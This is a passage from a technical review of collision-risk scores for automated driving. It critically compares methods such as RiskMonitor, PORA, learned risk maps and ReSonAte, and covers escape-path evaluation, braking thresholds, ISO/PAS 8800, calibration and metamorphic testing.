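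Removing parts of the model shows what each contributes. With learned event times but an unadjusted physical safety time, the model's AUC on DeepAccident was 0.731. Letting the network adjust the safety time and its spread raised the AUC to 0.764, and the final correction raised it to 0.793. A version whose event times were not trained on evasive manoeuvres reached 0.821, but its correlation with evasive manoeuvres was only 0.082. The choice of version therefore depends on whether a developer wants to predict collisions or rank near misses.

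### A target built from the same formula

FutureRisk can't give a live warning because it needs the recorded future of every road user. Such a retrospective score is still useful for comparing planners or searching stored drives. EA needs only the current motion and takes about 5 milliseconds per frame.

The training target raises a separate problem. For each moment, Luo and colleagues take the time until the vehicles' outlines actually overlap and subtract the physical safety time. They convert the smallest difference, m, into a target between 0 and 1:

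y = 1 / (1 + e^m).

If the outlines never overlap, y is 0. If they do, the time left reaches zero at contact, so with a safety time of 2.5 seconds, m is at most −2.5 and y is at least 0.92. The target is therefore almost a yes-or-no record of contact, and the physical formula only affects how close y is to 1 when there is a collision.

The model and its target use the same safety time, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the safety time is right. The dataset's own collision labels provide a more independent check. Against those labels, the trained model did better than the target it learned from. The target had an AUC of only 0.648 when used as a score, partly because the overlap test misses some contacts.

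In another experiment, Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps until it had ample clearance at 6 m. A TTC score dropped from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 cm apart. FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 from one path to the next, which Luo and colleagues present as an advantage. But its changes added up to only 0.19, so its scores for the colliding path and the 6 m path differed by at most that much. A planner comparing paths needs a score that changes smoothly but still clearly separates a crash from a safe pass.

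The score can also rank planners differently from their collision rates. Luo and colleagues ran four planners on 13 to 15 clips each. UniAD had a lower average risk than VAD (0.382 against 0.423), although VAD collided less often. One clip caused nearly all of the difference. UniAD crashed after 0.6 seconds in that clip and scored 0.962, while VAD scored 0.975 without colliding, because at the end of the 4 seconds it was 3.4 m from another vehicle and still closing at about 4 m/s. VAD's high score is reasonable, since contact was less than a second away, but with so few clips, a single one can reverse the ranking.

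### Judging a metric by the last chance to escape

At the 2023 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (ESV) conference, Yan, Feng and colleagues from the University of Michigan and the US road safety agency presented a test of safety metrics whose correct answers don't depend on the metrics being tested. The test, described in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, replays a recorded trip and checks at each moment whether the ego vehicle could still have avoided the crash. The recording shows where the other vehicles went, so the test doesn't have to predict their behaviour. An optimisation program searches for a path that misses all of them and stays within the limits of tyre grip. The collision becomes unavoidable at the first moment when no such path exists, and a good metric must raise the alarm by then.

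The group tried this on TTC and on two metrics that account for reactions. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that other road users carry on as they were while the ego vehicle takes evasive action. The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes that another vehicle tries to cause a crash while the ego vehicle responds as well as possible.

In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre that ended safely, only MPrISM raised an alarm, because it predicted that the other car would swerve. When a car cut in sharply and caused a crash, only MPrISM raised the alarm on time. When two cars moved into the same lane and collided, all three missed it. MPrISM had represented each car as a single circle, and the cars' corners touched while the circles were still apart.

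*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds 5,050 simulated motorway trips, 50 of which end in a crash. MPrISM caught the largest number of dangerous moments, while PCM generally had a smaller share of false alarms. The ranking changed little when the group required alarms half a second or a full second before the crash became unavoidable. In a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, MPrISM gave a warning 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable, and PCM 0.5 seconds before. TTC gave no warning before then because it considers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the other car was entering from the side.

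The method would suit a direct comparison of EA, GSSM and the network of Li and colleagues, because its correct answers don't come from votes or TTC. But it has its own bias towards late deadlines. Its search for an escape path uses perfect knowledge of what other drivers will do, so it finds escapes that no driver could have known about. It also assumes that the other drivers would have behaved the same way whatever the ego vehicle did.

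The more serious problem is that any alarm on a trip without a crash counts as false, even if the driver avoided a crash by centimetres. The group chose this rule because it saw no objective way to define a near miss. A score trained on near-crashes would therefore be penalised for detecting the kind of event it was trained to detect.

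## Scores that guide the vehicle and tests in simulation

The test by Yan and colleagues shows whether an alarm came while an escape was still possible, but not whether the vehicle would have escaped, which depends on how it uses the score. The vehicle can brake whenever the score passes a threshold. A planner that compares several paths can add the score to each path's penalties for discomfort and lost time. It can also use a map with a risk value for each part of the road to slow down before a blind corner, even when no other road user is in view.

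### RiskMonitor: an alarm from inside the planner

An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network called RiskMonitor to such a planner without changing the planner. RiskMonitor relies on the information the planner has extracted from the camera images, whereas REDOUBT, the earlier check on a planner's decisions, assumes exact knowledge of the surrounding objects and lanes.

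During training, a collision loss penalizes these planners for planning a path too close to another road user. The loss depends on where the other road users actually went, so a vehicle on the road can't calculate it in advance. RiskMonitor instead learns to predict whether the loss will be above zero. It doesn't predict the size of the loss, which is a poor guide to severity because it reflects how much the vehicles' outlines overlap and not their speed.

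Its input is the planner's tokens, the lists of numbers from which the planner computes paths in its final step. There is one planning token for the ego vehicle and a set of motion tokens for the other road users. The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, combines them with an attention layer. RiskMonitor-G also receives the displacement between the ego vehicle's planned position and each road user's predicted position at six moments, from 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead. It gives each road user a its own score r_a and calculates

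risk = σ(m + max_a r_a),

where m is the result from the combined tokens and σ squeezes the sum into the range 0 to 1. If m is −2 and the most threatening road user scores 3, the risk is 0.73. If that road user scored 0, the risk would be 0.12. The formula uses the maximum because a single collision is enough.

### Results on 150 recorded scenes

Xiong and colleagues trained RiskMonitor on 700 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second clips from real drives, and tested it with four planners on 150 other scenes. They labelled a sample as a collision if the planned path came within 1 m of another road user's actual path in the next three seconds.

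Between 7.4% and 8.1% of samples met this definition, which is broader than the usual meaning of "collision". The rate for VAD, one of the planners, was 7.69%, while VAD's own evaluation code gives a collision rate of 0.35% at three seconds, so most of the labelled collisions are probably close passes.

The table gives the results for the planner UniAD, with 95% intervals in brackets. Random scores would have an average precision of about 0.08.

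| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 (0.859–0.940) | 0.618 (0.488–0.729) |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 (0.777–0.864) | 0.360 (0.251–0.466) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.815 (0.751–0.869) | 0.427 (0.305–0.562) |
| Rule-based check | 0.786 (0.726–0.842) | 0.366 (0.236–0.556) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.640 (0.589–0.687) | 0.116 (0.079–0.161) |

The rule-based check applies the 1 m rule to the planner's predictions of where other road users will go. The deep ensemble retrains part of the planner five times and counts how many versions fail that check. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the planner and measures how much the plan varies, which is a weak indicator of collisions.

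Frames from one scene resemble each other, so Xiong and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole scenes 2,000 times. The average-precision intervals for RiskMonitor-G and the deep ensemble overlap, but when the two were compared on the same resampled scenes, RiskMonitor-G's average precision was 0.191 higher (interval 0.081 to 0.294). This paired comparison is more informative because a hard set of scenes lowers both results together. On the other three planners, RiskMonitor-G had an AUC of about 0.90 to 0.91 and an average precision of 0.51 to 0.56. It beat the rule in average precision on every planner except SparseDrive, where the difference could be due to chance.

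With the planner's internal tokens alone, average precision was no better than the rule's on any planner. On UniAD, adding the displacements raised it by 0.17, and scoring each road user separately added another 0.09. Xiong and colleagues conclude that tokens and geometry complement each other, but they didn't test a network that had the geometry without the tokens, so how much the tokens add is still unclear.

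A monitor that depends on the planner's perception can also fail when the planner does. In 10.6% to 20.7% of the labelled collisions, the planner had not detected the object involved. On UniAD, with the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, RiskMonitor-G caught 78.8% of the collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones. On VAD, the figures were 70% and 75%. The gap on UniAD is probably due to UniAD passing on only the road users it is tracking. The UniAD results also exclude 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames because the planner was tracking no vehicles in them, so RiskMonitor had nothing to score.

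Xiong and colleagues also counted false alarms per minute of driving, merging consecutive alarms into one. RiskMonitor-G detected 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The test set contains 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure the monitor's performance at one false alarm an hour. Even that rate would be high for a system that brakes by itself.

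### Letting the alarm brake

Xiong and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recorded nuScenes scenes and puts another road user on a dangerous course. UniAD plans a path from these images, the simulated car moves, and the simulator generates the next images. The car began to brake at up to 6 m/s² as soon as RiskMonitor's output reached the threshold, and kept braking until the run ended.

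The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. Each column covers 1,000 runs, and the average weights the three types of danger equally.

| Type of danger | UniAD alone | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
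| Average | 63.9 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

RiskMonitor-G cut the collision rate by 62.9%, from 63.9% to 23.7%. The rule, which needs no training, achieved about three quarters of that reduction, lowering the rate to 33.3%. The gap between the two versions of RiskMonitor is too small to mean much, since it is smaller than the gap between two results for UniAD without any monitor. UniAD had a collision rate of 68.7% in the simulator's original tests and 63.9% when Xiong and colleagues ran it again.

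The results for oncoming vehicles show why it helps to test a score by letting the vehicle act on it. On the simulator's data, RiskMonitor-G separated dangerous moments from safe ones better than RiskMonitor-T (AUC 0.872 against 0.776), yet it prevented fewer collisions with oncoming vehicles. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether alarms come early enough when time is shortest, and stopping is an imperfect response to a vehicle approaching head-on. But these runs come from only five recorded scenes, so a single scene can move the collision rate by up to 20 percentage points.

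### PORA: a cost from predicted positions

A planner needs a graded risk score to choose between paths, because several may all be below the alarm threshold. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps*, Wang, Yeo and colleagues (2025) propose one called probabilistic occupancy risk assessment (PORA). It starts from a forecast that divides the road into cells and gives the probability that another road user will occupy each cell at each future moment.

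PORA places a box around the ego vehicle's planned position at each moment and considers only the cells inside it. The width of the box is the ego vehicle's width plus the length of the longest road user nearby, which allows for a vehicle crossing at a right angle. The length is the two vehicles' lengths plus the stopping distance:

stopping distance = v × reaction time + v²/(2 × deceleration).

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 20 m. If both vehicles are 4.5 m long, the box is 29 m long at this speed and 69 m long at 20 m/s. Since the longest road user sets the size of every box, a 12 m bus widens the box around a 2 m wide car from 6.5 m to 14 m.

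Each cell has a probability that a road user there would cause a collision, P(C|O). This is 1 in an inner area about the size of the two vehicles side by side, and falls towards the edge of the box. PORA multiplies it by the forecast probability that the cell is occupied, P(O), and adjusts the result for the change in that probability since the previous moment, ΔP. It then takes the highest value of any cell:

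PORA = max over cells of P(C|O) × P(O) × e^(β(ΔP − 1)).

The adjustment comes from the Cox model, which medical researchers use to relate changing conditions to survival. The adjustment stands in for relative speed, since a rising probability suggests that someone is approaching. With β = 1, chosen here for illustration, a cell in the inner area with an occupancy of 0.6 has a score of 0.33 if its occupancy has risen from 0.2, and 0.22 if it was already 0.6.

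That second result is odd because PORA makes no adjustment at the first forecast moment, so the same cell scores 0.6 at first and 0.22 a moment later, although nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues defend the reduction by saying the vehicle is well aware of a road user who stays in the same relative position. This makes sense for a car driving alongside, but not for one that is forecast to stay where a collision is certain.

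ΔP, the substitute for relative speed, is also rough. Wang and colleagues say it contains the same essential information, but its correlation with the actual change in distance was −0.51, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that change.

Using the maximum can also understate the risk. Suppose another car is certain to enter the inner area but is equally likely to end up in any of ten cells. If the forecast marks only the car's centre, each cell has a probability of 0.1, so the maximum is 0.1 even though a collision is certain. Adding up the cells would give 1. The maximum is therefore more optimistic than the sum in this case, although Wang and colleagues call it conservative.

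### Training a driver with the score

Wang and colleagues evaluated PORA through the driving it produces. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, to train controllers in the traffic simulator SUMO. The reward at each moment was

r = −αT − δC − γR,

where T is travel time, C is a penalty for conflicts, R is the risk score, and α, δ and γ are weights. A conflict meant that a two-dimensional TTC fell below 2 seconds. The controllers differed only in the score they used for R. The table gives the average number of conflicts per episode.

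| Score used in training | Mixed traffic | Urban | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORA | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.097 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.254 | 0.261 | 0.144 |
| Density planner | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.158 |
| Ordinary TTC | 0.314 | 0.372 | 0.181 |

The density planner uses the same kind of occupancy forecast as PORA but without the adjustment for change. In the three settings, PORA's controller had 49%, 44% and 33% fewer conflicts than the controller trained on two-dimensional TTC, which was the best alternative in each.

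Wang and colleagues also added rare dangers to the simulation and counted collisions, which are a better measure because they don't depend on TTC. When pedestrians stepped out between junctions, PORA's controller had 8.7 collisions per 100 episodes, compared with 13.9 for the density planner and 18.3 for ordinary TTC. When vehicles cut in and braked on a motorway, the rates were 6.3, 10.1 and 12.5, respectively. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for any of these results.

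PORA's advantage shrank somewhat in cities that were not used in training. Compared with the mixed test, its conflicts rose by 19% in Pittsburgh and 22% in Austin, while the other controllers' conflicts rose by 4% to 9%. PORA still had the fewest conflicts in both cities.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring risk better. The reward already penalized every controller for conflicts defined by two-dimensional TTC, so using TTC again as the risk score added little new information, while PORA added a forecast. Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they turned TTC into a penalty comparable with a score between 0 and 1. If the conversion made one penalty larger than the other, the controller with the larger penalty would drive more cautiously regardless of how good its score was. Travel times would help settle this, but the results include them only as part of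 the total reward.

A direct comparison of scores in safe and crash scenarios gives a more modest result. Wang and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It was 0.292 for PORA and 0.109 for ordinary TTC. If the distributions were bell curves of equal width and the divergence used natural logarithms, these values would correspond to AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.63. PORA separates the scenarios better than TTC, but its scores for safe and crash scenarios still overlap a lot.

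### A map that includes hidden areas

PORA depends on a forecast of road users that the vehicle has detected. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* adds road users the vehicle can't see, such as a car behind a lorry at a junction. Recorded drives contain few dangerous encounters of this kind, so the method generates them. It places imaginary vehicles at random positions and speeds in hidden stretches of lane. A diffusion model then gives them realistic paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. A further term steers the imaginary vehicles towards the ego vehicle while keeping them on the road.

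The map combines two values for each half-metre cell. Flow risk is high where many possible paths pass, and collision risk is high where they come close to the ego vehicle's own path at the same moment. The total is

R = αR_flow + βR_collision,

where α and β are weights. A neural network learns to predict this total along the planned path from the road layout and the area that the vehicle can see, which takes about 7 milliseconds. The planner then adds the following cost to its costs for jerky speed changes, slow progress and closeness to visible obstacles:

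risk cost = Σ_i R_i v_i².

Here R_i is the risk at point i and v_i is the speed there. The penalty for passing a point with a risk of 0.5 is 50 at 10 m/s and 12.5 at 5 m/s. Slowing down therefore reduces the penalty a lot where a hidden vehicle might emerge, and only a little elsewhere.

The test used 100 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which a hidden road user interacted with the ego vehicle. The planner controlled only the vehicle's speed on a fixed path. In the table, critical frames are those with less than 3 seconds to a collision, and the risk score is the map's risk summed over the distance travelled.

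| Planner | Average minimum TTC | Critical frames | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk map | 7.72 s | 5.41 | 0.68 |
| Risk map without generated dangers | 4.91 s | 10.02 | 0.71 |
| Speed limit from all reachable positions | 4.37 s | 10.64 | 0.30 |
| Predicted paths of hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 14.35 | 1.24 |
| No account of hidden areas | 3.59 s | 16.29 | 1.38 |

The risk score uses the same modelled risk that supplied the training labels, so it is not an independent measure. A planner that follows the map should do well on it almost by construction. Even so, the planner that limits speed according to every position a hidden vehicle could reach had less than half the risk score of the map-following planner. The paper attributes this to cautious speeds, which lower the score.

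The first two columns are better evidence because TTC doesn't come from the map. At ten frames a second, the map reduced the critical time in each scene from about 1.6 to 0.5 seconds. The generated dangers account for a large part of this reduction, since the critical time was 1.0 second without them. But TTC also tends to rise when a vehicle slows down, and the paper reports no travel times or delays. The results support the claim that the map creates larger safety margins, but they don't show how much needless slowing this causes.

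### What closed-loop tests leave open

In a closed-loop test, unlike a replay, the score can change the outcome, so the test shows whether the alarm and the response work in the time available. The Waymo test of the risk map is between the two, because the ego vehicle changes speed but the road users around it can't respond.

The dangers in all of these simulations are scripted. NeuroNCAP uses three types, and Wang and colleagues chose which rare events to add to SUMO. A 62.9% reduction in collisions therefore applies to the mixture of dangers tested. The average would be different if oncoming vehicles made up half the runs, and these tests don't measure how often such dangers occur on real roads.

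Simulated road users may also be easier to predict than real ones. Drivers in SUMO follow programmed rules, and Wang and colleagues' preferred version of the occupancy forecaster was trained partly on SUMO traffic. Its forecasts may therefore be more accurate in SUMO than on a real street, which would make PORA's test results look too good. In NeuroNCAP, the planner sees computer reconstructions of real scenes, which may make some objects easier or harder to detect.

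The most serious gap is the lack of a test for needless braking. Every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so a car that braked as soon as each run began would not be penalised. Xiong and colleagues don't report how such a car would do, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from recognising danger rather than stopping early. They acknowledge that the simulator can't measure the effect on smooth driving, and they don't claim that the system is ready for real roads. Adding runs in which nothing dangerous happens, and counting stops per hour, would show how often the system brakes needlessly.

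### Choosing a threshold

Xiong and colleagues set the braking threshold on scenes separate from the test scenes, choosing the value that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They divided the scenes into five groups and tested each in turn, which gave five thresholds for RiskMonitor-G, ranging from 0.40 to 0.76. At one of them, RiskMonitor-G caught 90.5% of the dangerous moments and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the safe ones. At another, which they had to set using a single scene, it caught only 44.4% and wrongly flagged 14.2%. A threshold that varies this much between small sets of scenes is unlikely to suit a new city without adjustment.

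Youden's J also doesn't account for how rare danger is. A false positive rate of 7.3% means that about one safe moment in 14 triggers the brakes, and because the car doesn't release the brake, one false alarm is enough to stop it. A NeuroNCAP run has about 11 scored moments, so if errors were independent, an entirely safe run of that length would have a better than even chance of ending in a needless stop. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, which lowers that chance.

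A threshold that reflects the consequences would weigh the two errors against each other. Suppose a collision costs M, a needless stop costs F, and braking always prevents the collision. If the probability of a collision is p, braking is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so the threshold is

p = F/(F + M).

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability of a collision reaches about 1%, or about 0.01% if a collision is 10,000 times as bad. This calculation works only if the score is a true probability. RiskMonitor's score may not be, because its training data contain far more danger than ordinary traffic.

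Wang and colleagues suggest using more than one threshold. In their example, the vehicle continues if PORA is below 0.65, looks for another path if it is between 0.65 and 0.9, and brakes if it is above 0.9. Changing the path is a milder response than stopping, so a false alarm in the middle range does less harm. They took these thresholds from the same simulated scenarios they used to compare PORA with TTC, and they recommend adjusting the thresholds for other conditions.

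When the score is a cost, choosing its weight raises the same problem. If the risk map's weight is too high, the vehicle crawls past every parked van, and if it is too low, the map has no effect.

### What the safety standards require

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for machine learning in road vehicles. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. ISO explains that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for such detailed requirements. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for their own project, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptably low, with evidence for each step.

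According to ISO, the specification covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It applies both to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A planner that uses PORA or the risk map would fall in the first group, and RiskMonitor with its brake would fall in the second.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed processor, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. If RiskMonitor overlooks a bus because UniAD didn't detect it, nothing has malfunctioned, so the failure falls under the concepts of ISO 21448. Developers identify the hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover.

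Several clauses of ISO's specification are relevant to the gaps in these experiments. They cover metrics and threshold design, training and test data, and virtual testing compared with physical testing. Another clause covers the period after sale, when manufacturers collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument, and validate and approve a retrained model again before using it. None of the three scores has evidence from vehicles on the road, so an assurance argument for any of them would lack the post-sale part.

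A draft of the ISO specification also lists redundancy and confidence calibration among the measures that developers can take. RiskMonitor provides only partial redundancy because it relies on the same cameras and perception as the planner it checks. A separate radar that could also trigger the brake would be more likely to detect the missed bus.

ISO already plans to revise the specification. A planned series of full international standards begins with definitions and concepts in ISO's *Road Vehicles*. The German standards institute, DIN, lists two related ISO projects that began on 2 June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Common metrics would be useful because RiskMonitor, PORA and the risk map each measure danger differently.

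## Whether the number can be trusted as a probability and behaves sensibly

A car that brakes when the chance of a collision passes 1% needs a score where 1% means about one collision in a hundred such moments. Ranking tests can't check this because they use only the order of the scores. Checking it requires counting how many collisions follow at each level of predicted risk. Crashes are rare, so engineers also use easier checks of how the score behaves when a scene changes or differs from the training data.

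### Comparing stated risks with collisions

A reliability diagram groups scenes by predicted risk and plots each group's average predicted risk against the share of its scenes that ended in a collision. For a well-calibrated score, the points lie on the diagonal. The table gives the data for such a diagram, using 1,000 invented scenes.

| Stated risk | Scenes | Collisions predicted | Collisions observed | Observed share |
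|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 8 | 1% |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 6 | 4% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

The groups are in the right order, but the score predicts 180 collisions and only 24 occur.

The Brier score measures such errors as the average squared difference between the stated risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

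In the Brier score, a scene with a stated risk of 80% contributes 0.04 if it ends in a collision and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The invented risk score gets 0.066. Replacing its three values with the observed collision rates lowers this to 0.022. The order of the scenes doesn't change, so the area under the ROC curve and the AUPRC stay the same. Giving every scene the average risk of 2.4% would get 0.023, which is better than the original 0.066 even though it doesn't distinguish riskier scenes from safer ones.

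A score can rank scenes perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose ten scenes in 1,000 end in a collision, and a model scores those ten at 0.9 and the other 990 at 0.5. Its AUC and AUPRC are both 1, but its scores, read as probabilities, add up to 504 expected collisions instead of ten.

Another common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0.156 for the table. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that grade steps of reasoning, notes that this error falls to zero if a model always returns the average. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a measure of ranking.

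Calibration errors are also easy to underestimate when events are rare. If the true risk is 0.01% and the score gives 1%, the gap is less than one percentage point, but the score is 100 times the true risk. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), a paper on collisions between pieces of space debris, therefore treats calibration errors as ratios. Ratios would also suit traffic, where the risk threshold for braking may be a small fraction of 1%.

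Scores with coarse scales can't be calibrated for rare events unless they return exactly zero most of the time. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) proves this for a model that extracts information from police crash reports. If δ is the smallest nonzero risk a model can give and ρ is the true average risk, the share of exact zeros must be at least 1 − ρ/δ for the model to be calibrated. If one traffic scene in 10,000 is dangerous, a language model that answers in whole percentages would have to answer "0%" at least 99% of the time.

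If a score ranks scenes well, engineers can often correct its calibration afterwards. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a curve from score to observed frequency that never falls. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) compares it with two other calibration methods on lane-change predictions. Before correction, when the model gave a probability between 20% and 40%, drivers changed lanes considerably more often than that. Collisions, unlike lane changes, may be too rare to reveal such an error. Even in the invented table, eight collisions in 800 scenes are compatible with a true risk from about 0.4% to 2%.

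### ReSonAte: from hazard diagrams to a collision rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to check absolute risk against outcomes, using a simulator, where collisions are plentiful. It estimated collisions per minute from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to trace how hazards develop. In the diagram, threats on the left lead to a loss of control in the middle, which leads to harmful consequences on the right. Barriers can stop each step.

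In their example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and only an automatic emergency brake with its own radar can prevent a collision. The collision rate is

R = [T₁(1 − B₁) + T₂(1 − B₂)] × (1 − B₃),

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles encountered per minute, B₁ and B₂ are the driving network's chances of handling them, and B₃ is the brake's chance of preventing the collision.

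Suppose the car meets one pedestrian and two vehicles a minute, the network handles 90% of them, and the brake prevents 80% of the remaining collisions. The rate is (0.1 + 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.06 a minute. If a blurred camera lowers the network's success to 60%, the rate rises to 0.24. The chance of at least one collision in the next minute is then 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%. (These values are illustrative.)

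Hartsell and colleagues estimated each barrier's success rate by simulating one threat at a time under different conditions. For the driving network, they used 300 simulations and seven signals: a blur alarm and a blockage alarm for each of three cameras, plus a monitor for unfamiliar images. For the brake, they used rainfall and radar failure. While the car drives, the current signals determine the success rates, and the formula gives a new collision rate in 0.3 milliseconds.

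ReSonAte was then tested on 608 simulated drives with varying weather and camera faults. The drives averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The test compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with this fixed average by calculating how probable each made the number of collisions in each drive. The logarithms of these probabilities added up to −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the fixed rate. This is strong evidence that ReSonAte tracked real changes in risk, especially since the fixed rate was calculated from the same drives. But the improvement per drive was modest, as ReSonAte made the observed number of collisions about 5% more probable on average.

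When Hartsell and colleagues grouped the drives by estimated rate, estimates up to one collision a minute were close to the observed rates, while higher estimates were too high. The overestimates may occur because the method combines the signals as if they were independent. Suppose the driving network succeeds 80% of the time overall and 60% of the time when either of two alarms is on. With both on, the method gives 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 45%. If glare set off both alarms, the second adds no information and the true figure is still 60%. Such double counting would matter most in the worst conditions, where several alarms are on.

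The result is also weak evidence of accuracy in ordinary traffic. At 50 km/h, the American crash rate given earlier is about one crash in 900,000 minutes, and a method that is accurate near one crash a minute may be far off at such a low rate. ReSonAte also doesn't use the positions of other road users, so its rate is the same whether a pedestrian is 5 m or 50 m away. The rate describes how dangerous the present conditions are for this car.

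### The missing test on real crashes

Nobody seems to have published a reliability diagram based on real crashes for any learned scene score from 2025 or 2026. The evasive-acceleration team's fitted crash probabilities come close, but evasive acceleration is calculated with a formula rather than learned, and crashes were far more common in that test than on the road.

The dashcam models have the most crash data. Goldshmidt and colleagues define their network's output as the probability that the ego vehicle will be in a collision within a set time, but they trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and normal clips and counted near-collisions as dangerous. *Beyond the Beep* trained the network's successor on two safe clips for every dangerous one. It also used label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values and so discourages the network from giving the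 very low probabilities appropriate to ordinary driving.

The large version of that model and a smaller one have almost the same mean average precision on the Nexar test, 0.940 and 0.941, but their false positive rates are 4.6% and 9.7%, apparently at the same threshold of 0.75. An output of 0.75 therefore probably doesn't mean the same risk in both. The newest generation, *BADAS-3.0* (2026), still reports its collision anticipation results as average precision.

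Two other recent systems mention calibration, but neither checks its scores against what happened in real traffic. In *MotoSafety* (2026), predicted collision probabilities closely match the observed frequencies, but the riders were on a motorcycle simulator. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) combines American crash records with Waymo recordings to produce a safety score from 0 to 100. Its "calibration layer" relies on published road-safety research, not on what happened after the scenes it scored.

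A company with a large fleet could properly test whether the scores are accurate probabilities. If a stated risk of 0.1% is correct, about 10,000 separate moments at that level should produce about ten collisions, enough to estimate the true rate to within a factor of about two. Nexar has already run a model on millions of drives. Counting the collisions at each score would supply the missing calibration diagram, as long as the count included drives with low scores.

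### Moving a car closer

Some checks need no crash data. If a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, nobody knows the exact risk, but cutting the gap to 15 m should not lower the score. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. They change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) applies this to networks that keep a car in its lane, where mirroring the camera image, for example, should reverse the steering angle.

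In the example scene, DRAC is 2.5 m/s². It passes both tests because it rises to 3.3 m/s² if the gap shrinks from 20 m to 15 m, and to 3.6 m/s² if the gap stays at 20 m and the closing speed rises to 12 m/s.

GSSM, the score learned from ordinary spacing, always rises when the gap shrinks and everything else stays fixed, because a smaller gap is rarer under any spacing distribution. It may not rise with closing speed, because the network uses closing speed to predict normal spacing. As an invented example, suppose the gap is 10 m, σ is 0.5, and the network predicts a median gap of 20 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s. There is then an even chance that none of about eight ordinary encounters would be as close, and the score, the base-10 logarithm of that number, is 0.9. Suppose that at 7 m/s the network predicts a median of 16 m, perhaps because many drivers who close in that fast are about to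 overtake. The number of encounters falls to about 3.6 and the score to about 0.6, although the danger has increased. GSSM's formula allows this, and testing the published model at different closing speeds would show how often it happens.

Li and colleagues turned the same rules into training pairs, so a score trained on those pairs should pass more often. They apply the rules only "under locally comparable interaction conditions". This restriction is needed because a rule such as "closer is riskier" can be wrong.

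Suppose two cars are each 30 m from the point where their paths cross at right angles, both travelling at 10 m/s. They will collide in about 3 seconds. If one car were 20 m further forward, the distance between them would drop from 42 m to 32 m, but that car would cross 2 seconds before the other arrived and they would not collide. The risk score should therefore fall, even though the cars are closer together.

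The angle between the vehicles' paths also matters. Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023), in *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, represent each vehicle's uncertain future position as a bell curve. If the curves are round, their formula gives two vehicles passing side by side the same high risk as two that pass equally close at a right angle. If the curves are stretched along the direction of travel, the formula rates the parallel pass as safe.

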